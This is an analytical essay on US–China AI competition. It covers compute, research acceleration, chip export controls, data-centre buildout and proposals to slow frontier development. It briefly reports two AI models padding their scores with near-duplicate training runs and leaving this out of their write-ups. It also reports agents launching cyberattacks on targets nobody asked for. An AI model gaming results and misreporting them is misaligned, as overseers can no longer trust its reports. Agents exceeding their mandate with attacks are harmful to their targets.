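Lifland and colleagues used several methods, with typical results between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from the same METR estimate. In their model, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November had also been less than 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong, but METR's range is so wide that its estimate could also be wrong.

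By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how staff did the tasks in each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each category was. No category was fully automated.

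An obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. By Amdahl's law, even if Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it led, research would speed up by only 1.35x. A 1.7x speed-up would also require a lot of help with the remaining tasks, which is possible, since Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

AI does much worse when it has to do research alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a model. Human researchers had recently found one, but neither model had seen their paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would improve their scores, and played this down or left it out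 in their write-ups. Two newer models, which probably had seen the paper, still couldn't match the human method's gain.

These results are consistent with METR's. Anthropic's researchers choose the ideas and check the results, while Claude does a growing share of the work in between. Owen and Bye's test covers only one invention, but it suggests that research still needs people for the most important steps, which will limit the speed-up until AI can do them.

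Ege Erdil, whose formula for running models appeared earlier and who now works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether AI could keep accelerating research with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data.

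### What acceleration does to a short lead

Faster research can make a lead more valuable even if the lead stays the same length in months. Suppose B follows the same path as A, seven months later. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so B is about eight points behind. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same seven-month lag puts B about 16 points behind.

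The same thing happens when the lead is converted into compute. If better methods normally cut the compute needed for a task by 3x a year, a seven-month lead is worth 1.9 times the compute. If progress is twice as fast, the lead is worth 3.6 times the compute, and if it is three times as fast, the lead cancels B's sevenfold advantage. At ten times the normal speed, seven months contain almost six years of ordinary progress, worth about 600 times the compute, which is more than B could make up for with chips.

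Premises 1 and 4 depend on the pace of research. A seven-month lead is narrow at the pace of 2023 to 2025, but it could be enormous at the pace Lifland and colleagues expect after 2027.

Theft could end such a lead at any point. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher developed in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly warns that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. After such a theft in the thought experiment, B would have A's model and seven times as many chips to run it on. A's lead would be safe only if A could protect its research better than American companies seem able to now.

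### Whether research needs more chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If AI supplies unlimited researchers but the number of chips stays the same, they may have to wait for their experiments to finish. In that case, the country with the most chips would improve its AI fastest, even if it started slightly behind.

Economists describe this with a formula much like the one for a whole economy:

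R = ( ½K^ρ + ½L^ρ )^(1/ρ)

Here R is the speed of research, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labor, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, so R can't rise above K × 2^(−1/ρ).

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case where ρ is −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up progress by only about 30x. The limit depends heavily on ρ, and it rises in proportion to compute:

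| ρ | Highest research speed for A | Highest research speed for B, with seven times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32x | 224x |
| −1 | 2x | 14x |
| −4 | 1.2x | 8.3x |

If ρ is −0.2, A could still have a dramatic intelligence explosion before reaching the limit. If ρ is −4, automating research would hardly help A, and B's extra chips would matter far more than A's better model.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from limited data on AI companies' compute and wages. Labor can replace compute quite easily in their main model, but hardly at all in their second, which allows for experiments that grow along with the largest training runs.

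The dispute is largely about how big experiments have to be. If a method that works on a small model also works on a large one, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. Josephson, in a guest essay for Epoch AI, calls this a key crux. Some of the most important past improvements, such as the Transformer, help more at larger scales, so small tests would have understated their value.

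In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute needed to develop 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. That favors countries with many chips, but worldwide sales of AI compute have been growing faster, about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett also found that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically, which suggests that a country with fewer chips can still invent a lot.

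The value of a slight lead may also depend on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. If an improvement lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, they work faster, but the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. However, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that allowing for the compute used in experiments cuts the effective figure to about a third, which puts it below 1. In that case, progress would slow down unless developers kept adding chips.

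Extra chips also can't help with research tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: it gets more research work out of each chip, and it shrinks the share of tasks that need a human. B's additional compute gives it more research work but leaves the human share unchanged. Suppose A's model can do 90% of research tasks at ten times human speed, while B's model can do 80% and, with seven times the compute, does them at 70 times human speed. By Amdahl's law, A's research goes 5.3 times as fast as before and B's goes 4.7 times as fast, so A's better model slightly outweighs B's extra compute.

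Most of these arguments imply that the United States has an advantage over China in research, because it has several times as many chips and also has the best model to do the research. The dispute over whether research depends on chips or on the best model matters more for whether China could catch up by building chips, and for a country like B that leads in only one of the two.

### From deployment to better models

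A country that runs a lot of AI can also use the results to improve its models. One way is to sell AI services and spend the money on chips for research. Epoch AI reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. But once a few companies use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as factories make new ones. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach that position by 2028.

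To pay for research this way, a company has to charge well above cost. OpenAI used about 44% of its compute to serve users in 2025. A company with that split has to earn about 2.3 times the cost of the chips that serve its users to pay for all its chips. It can do that with a model customers can't get elsewhere. If several companies offer equally good models, competition pushes prices down toward cost and leaves little for research. So a lead in deployment pays for research most easily when the company is already ahead in algorithms. B might need its government to pay for its research instead.

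Deployment also produces data. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, rewrites it or deletes it an hour later, the model's developer learns how useful it was, which an isolated laboratory can't easily find out. Developers also find rare mistakes sooner when more people use the model. If a model makes a certain error once in a million tasks, a company that handles a million tasks a day will see it about once a day, while a small laboratory may never see it.

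Cursor shows how quickly a company can use such feedback. Its developers test a new version of their Composer model every five hours and release it if it has improved, according to the researcher Charlie O'Neill in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a podcast discussion. Cursor started with Moonshot's research and added what it learned from its own users. But O'Neill also warned that after hundreds of small updates for a particular company or task, a model starts to forget general skills, and that the training methods that avoid this add little new knowledge.

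The overall importance of data from users is unclear. Dwarkesh Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a study of public training data from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in early training than better model designs did. But most of the improvement came from filtering text more carefully and generating artificial examples, which researchers can do without customers. A Forethought author examined the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years to collect, and came to doubt that this would stop an intelligence explosion. Data from users probably matters more for work that leaves little text behind, such as running a factory.

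A country can also deploy its models widely without getting any of these benefits. When Airbnb runs a Qwen model on its own servers, Alibaba gets no money and no record of what went wrong. China's open-weight models reach many users this way, but their developers learn much less from that use than OpenAI learns from ChatGPT.

B can improve its algorithms most directly by using its chips for experiments. Suppose compute has a weight of two-thirds in research and labor one-third, as in the estimate that lowers r. With equal staff and seven times the compute, B's research would run about 3.7 times as fast as A's. If progress rose in proportion to research speed, B would close a nine-month gap in less than four months and then pull ahead.

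The real rivalry between the US and China suggests that this is too simple. By the same formula, having five times China's compute should make American research nearly three times as fast, so the American lead should have grown by almost two years every year. Instead, China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers can learn from American models and methods, which takes fewer resources than discovering everything themselves, and they may have made up for some of the missing compute with more researchers. Copying should help B at least as much, because B is also the follower and has far more chips to test what it copies on.

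B would have to give up some deployment to do this. If it used three-sevenths of its compute for research, its experiments would have three times as much compute as A has in total, and B could still run four times as many AI workers as A.

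## How the argument has been used in policy

People who agree that the capacity to run AI matters can still want very different policies. Some want to keep chips away from China, while others think the American lead in chips is already large enough for the United States to slow its AI research.

### Chips for running models

In early 2025, American export controls still allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip with weak arithmetic but fast memory. Somala made the clearest case for stopping the sales in *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk. The essay relies on premise 2, that chips limit how much AI a country can run. By Somala's figures, the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at its peak than the H100, even though the H100 is far better at arithmetic.

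Somala wanted the government to ban chip sales to China early because chips stay useful longer for running models than for training them. The arithmetic speed of AI chips has tripled about every two years, while their memory speed and capacity have grown only about 1.6-fold in the same period. At those rates, a four-year-old chip has 11% of a new chip's arithmetic speed but 39% of its memory bandwidth, so it can still serve users long after it is obsolete for training. If the ban came late, China would still have years of use left in the chips it had already bought.

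This claim has only partly held up. In 2026, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents was growing much faster than its arithmetic capacity. The newest machines had improved most at a kind of work that Somala expected older chips to keep doing well.

Somala also thought that efficient Chinese software could more than cancel out the controls. DeepSeek's R1 model cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. If China had one-fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the efficiency, it could run twice as much AI as the United States. This reverses Heim's argument, because better algorithms would make up for a shortage of chips. But OpenAI's prices probably exaggerated the gap, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. By April 2026, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost roughly as much to run as a comparable American model, and at equal efficiency,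 China in Somala's example would run only one-fifteenth as much AI as the United States.

The American government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, then announced in July that it would allow sales again. Chinese officials responded by discouraging companies from buying it.

### The H200 sales that mostly didn't happen

Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is better than the H20 for both training and running models. In January 2026, the government began reviewing applications case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes that month's signals as mixed, because Congress was becoming more interested in restricting China's use of chips located abroad just as the administration reopened direct sales.

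The US government approved ten buyers for Nvidia's AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Opponents had good reason to worry about the effect on deployment, since IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage in newly produced compute from at least 21-fold to less than sevenfold.

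Actual sales were much smaller than that. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, or around 80,000 chips if each cost about $30,000. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so those chips have less than a tenth of the computing power of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 imports. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favor Chinese chips for running models. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because China hadn't approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

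If the figure of 600,000 chips is right, they have a third as much computing power as all the AI chips on Chinese territory at the end of 2025. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter. Many of the chips may date from earlier quarters, or Reuters's two anonymous sources may have overstated the number.

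Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The mainland had plenty of power but too few chips. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 server draws up to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 600,000 chips would need almost 0.8 GW, more than four times the IT power of Huawei's Horinger data center.

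Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government would let in. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) on the mainland, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is almost 15 times the quarter's sales of licensed chips, so H200 sales alone are a poor measure of how much American hardware Chinese companies are trying to buy.

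On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Whether controls backfire

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. In April he called doing so "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but people outside the company also worry that export controls will backfire.

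Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that the controls had slowed Chinese AI developers in the near term but had also pushed China to build a nearly complete chip industry of its own. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market.

If the export controls keep Nvidia out of China, Chinese companies' market share rises even if they don't make more chips. China also began trying in 2014 to become a leading chipmaker, years before the controls.

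The H200 episode is more informative. The United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, but China kept most of them out. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. So loosening the controls in 2026 did little to win back the market or slow China's push for self-reliance. It might have done more in 2022, before Beijing had committed so much to replacing American technology.

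Others defend the controls as a way to protect research. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and argues that the controls defend democracies' lead in compute. On this view, the controls matter most if superintelligence is close. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* suggests that looser controls may make sense if progress levels off instead.

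The deployment argument, however, implies that chips would still be worth restricting if progress levels off and every country has good models, because the number of copies each country can run should then matter more. But restricting them would achieve less than Heim's idea of virtual employees implies. As long as most firms haven't worked out what to do with AI, halving China's chips would reduce its economy's potential gains from AI by much less than half.

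On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip export controls by renting chips in data centers abroad. Data centers with advanced American chips now need a license to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

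This could affect more compute than the H200 decision did, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organizations could use about a million H100-equivalents abroad. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, Technopolis News reports. That would buy 1.1 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's best chips at $40,000 each, although some of them would have served customers outside China. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it is too early to tell how well the government can enforce it.

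### Building at home and with allies

The United States can also increase its lead in deployment by building faster. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, written as advice for the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, argues that whoever delivers infrastructure fastest will win the race. It estimates that expansion through 2030 will take 80 to 160 million H100-equivalents, 40 to 90 GW of power and about $2 trillion. CSIS considers electricity the most urgent need. It wants the government to use emergency powers to speed up permits, prepare federal land for data centers and help finance nuclear plants.

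OpenAI, which would benefit from most of these policies, helped pay for the research. CSIS treats demand for computing as almost unlimited and studies only supply, so it assumes premise 3 and leaves adoption to later research.

CSIS's target for chips looks easier to reach now than it did in 2025. CSIS thought its high figure was about 30 times what American firms would have at the end of that year, which implies that they would have around 5 million H100-equivalents. More recent estimates put the American total at about 14 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and the United States keeps buying three-quarters of the chips, that total will pass 160 million in 2028. Finding electricity for the chips will be harder, though companies have already found ways to bypass the public grid.

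In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled what a 100 MW AI data center would earn and cost over 12 years in each of ten countries. They then changed one assumption at a time. In the United States, the data center is worth about $10 billion over its life, and these changes reduce its value:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
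| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The data center would bring in nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay would postpone over $2 billion in revenue. The owner would lose less than that, because most of the money would still come in later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidizing a profitable industry.

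Europe's program for large AI data centers is an example of how much time governments can lose. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the program. The same month, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, the site was running about 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing a formal call for proposals.

In the model's ranking, the United Arab Emirates comes first and the United States second, mainly because companies can build quickly there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth. India would rise from fifth to second if it could build a year faster.

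These rankings measure what a data center earns for its owner, which may have little to do with how much the host country gains. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want data centers in democracies partly because they think the countries that host AI will influence who controls it and how people use it. They therefore want democracies to share fast-track permits and cooperate on critical minerals and safety research. But the UAE, which isn't a democracy, ranks first in their model, so companies would have a financial reason to build outside these democracies, at least if they expected the Gulf to be safe.

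The United States is also trying to sell its AI abroad. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications. This could bring in revenue that Chinese developers don't get when foreigners download their models for free. But while chips are scarce, exporting them leaves fewer for American data centers. The United States gives up less by exporting chips if its data centers lack the power to run more of them.

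The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because they could end up in China. According to Morrison Foerster, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore add chips in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

### Low prices and open weights in China

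The Chinese government puts more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy than on having the best model. It may have decided that premises 3 and 4 are right, or it may be adapting to a shortage of chips. Chan argues in his testimony that both explanations are true.

According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, and aren't trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. This goal is older than the chip shortage. China published a national AI plan in 2017, five years before the United States restricted sales of AI chips, and AI Plus continues in the same direction.

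China might have chosen to build robots even with unlimited chips, because they use many of the same parts as electric cars and smartphones, which it already makes in huge numbers. The Chinese company Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies have some of the best robot software, but Chan thinks they may struggle to manufacture as many robots as Chinese companies.

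Chinese developers' focus on efficiency looks like a response to scarcity. They use models that activate only a small part of their weights for each token, and they store weights in less precise formats to save memory. American developers do this too, but Chan says it is much more central to research in China, "largely out of necessity." Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on data centers and equipment in 2025 alone. Alibaba and DeepSeek both talk about achieving AGI, so a lack of interest in the frontier doesn't explain their lower spending.

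Publishing a model's weights can spare the developer's scarce chips and make the model popular with programmers who want something cheap. By April 2026, users had downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. But American companies earned far more money directly from their models. If Chinese developers had enough chips to serve everyone, some would probably keep their best models closed and charge for them.

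Beijing's handling of the H200 is hard to explain if deployment is its main goal. The government kept most of the chips out, apparently accepting less capacity now so that China would depend less on American suppliers later. This could work if the extra demand helps Chinese chipmakers improve, but in the meantime it makes AI scarcer and more expensive for Chinese firms.

Chan shares Heim's view that a country wins by turning AI into broad economic gains, but is less enthusiastic about export controls. He calls them "only partial solutions" and wants the United States to put most of its effort into fixing its own weaknesses, including slow growth in electricity supply, a lack of strong open-weight models and too little compute for university researchers.

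### Slowing down research

If a large lead in chips is worth more than a few months in research, the United States could give up some of those months to make AI safer. Anthropic's chief executive called for something like this in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

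In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. It would also limit the speed at which companies use AI to build better AI, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

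The formula for converting months into compute gives a rough price for each delay, assuming that it sets research back by its full length:

| Delay | Worth at 3x a year | Worth at 13x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.04x compute | 1.1x compute |
| Six weeks | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 60 days | 1.2x | 1.5x |
| 90 days | 1.3x | 1.9x |

With five times as much compute as China, the United States could lose 90 days and still have the equivalent of 2.6 to 3.8 times China's compute, not counting any remaining lead in models.

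The real loss from a wait should be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 1.7 times as fast. Researchers would do as much in 90 days with the old model as in 74 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait would set them back 16 days.

The delays could also add up. Suppose a much stronger model appeared every six months and each wait caused a 90-day delay. If China didn't slow down as well, a seven-month lead would be gone by the end of the third wait. If AI doubled the speed of research, a 90-day delay would be equivalent to 1.7 times the compute at the 3x rate, instead of 1.3 times. Each delay would then sacrifice more progress just as the dangers Amodei describes became more serious.

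In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can safely wait because its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, not a few months' lead in research. More compute lets the country run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the military.

A nine-to-one ratio is well above the roughly five-to-one ratio that includes the chips China rents abroad. Parrack's case for slowing down therefore depends partly on how well export controls keep China from renting chips.

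Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. At the end of 2025, Chinese organizations together could use about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI had. Pooling it all in one project would have left almost nothing for serving users, so China probably couldn't have kept this up for long. But in a short race to automate AI research, a national total may be a poor way to judge who is ahead.

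Amodei reasons differently because he doesn't accept premise 4. He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls while pursuing safety agreements with China. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that the controls could create a lead of perhaps two years, and that the United States could spend six months of it on safety. The actual lead is about seven months, so spending six on safety would leave about one month.

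Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would help China. This objection is strongest if being first decides the outcome and China keeps going at full speed. If most of the value of AI comes from running models that several countries have, a delay of a few months would help China much less.

Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) criticizes Amodei from the other side. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. Bauschard argues that energy, manufacturing, alliances and deployment also matter, and that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, the United States might not be able to control it either. This is a good challenge to the view that a lead of a few months would be both decisive and safe to use.

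Other critics distrust the source of the proposal to slow AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Karpf agrees that competition is pushing companies toward bad outcomes, but questions whether the industry should police itself. This objection would still apply if the United States could slow down with little risk.

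### Countries without frontier models

Most countries can't afford to compete for the best model, but they can choose whether to spend money on training their own models or on using existing ones. The case for using existing models rests on premises 1 and 4. If the strongest open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and few uses need the capabilities gained in those months, a country can get most of the benefit of AI without training a model from scratch.

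A country that builds one 100 MW data center, the size that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled, can run about 690 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips if all of the power goes to them, at a cost of roughly $3 billion to $4 billion. By Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, the racks could serve about 7.6 million short conversations at once, or around 200,000 agents with long inputs. Running around the clock, those agents would run for as many hours as roughly 870,000 full-time employees work. In a country with ten million workers, that equals almost 9% of the workforce.

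The same racks amount to about 124,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had almost 14 times as many at the end of 2025. A country with a single data center of this size could probably train a respectable model, but it would struggle to keep up as others improved. By the time its model was ready, a better one might be available for free.

Countries still have reasons to do some training. A foreign model may be weak in the local language or handle politically sensitive subjects in ways the country dislikes. People who have trained models also understand them better, which helps when something goes wrong. A government can get much of this by adapting an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Moonshot's. Chan notes that developers from Japan to Africa are already building on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

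A country whose firms use little AI could at first get more from training workers and helping companies reorganize than from building a data center, and it can rent computing abroad while it finds out how much it needs. But if it puts off building, its supply of computing may depend on decisions in Washington. By the end of November, a company in Thailand that had been planning early that month to buy advanced American chips needed a license.
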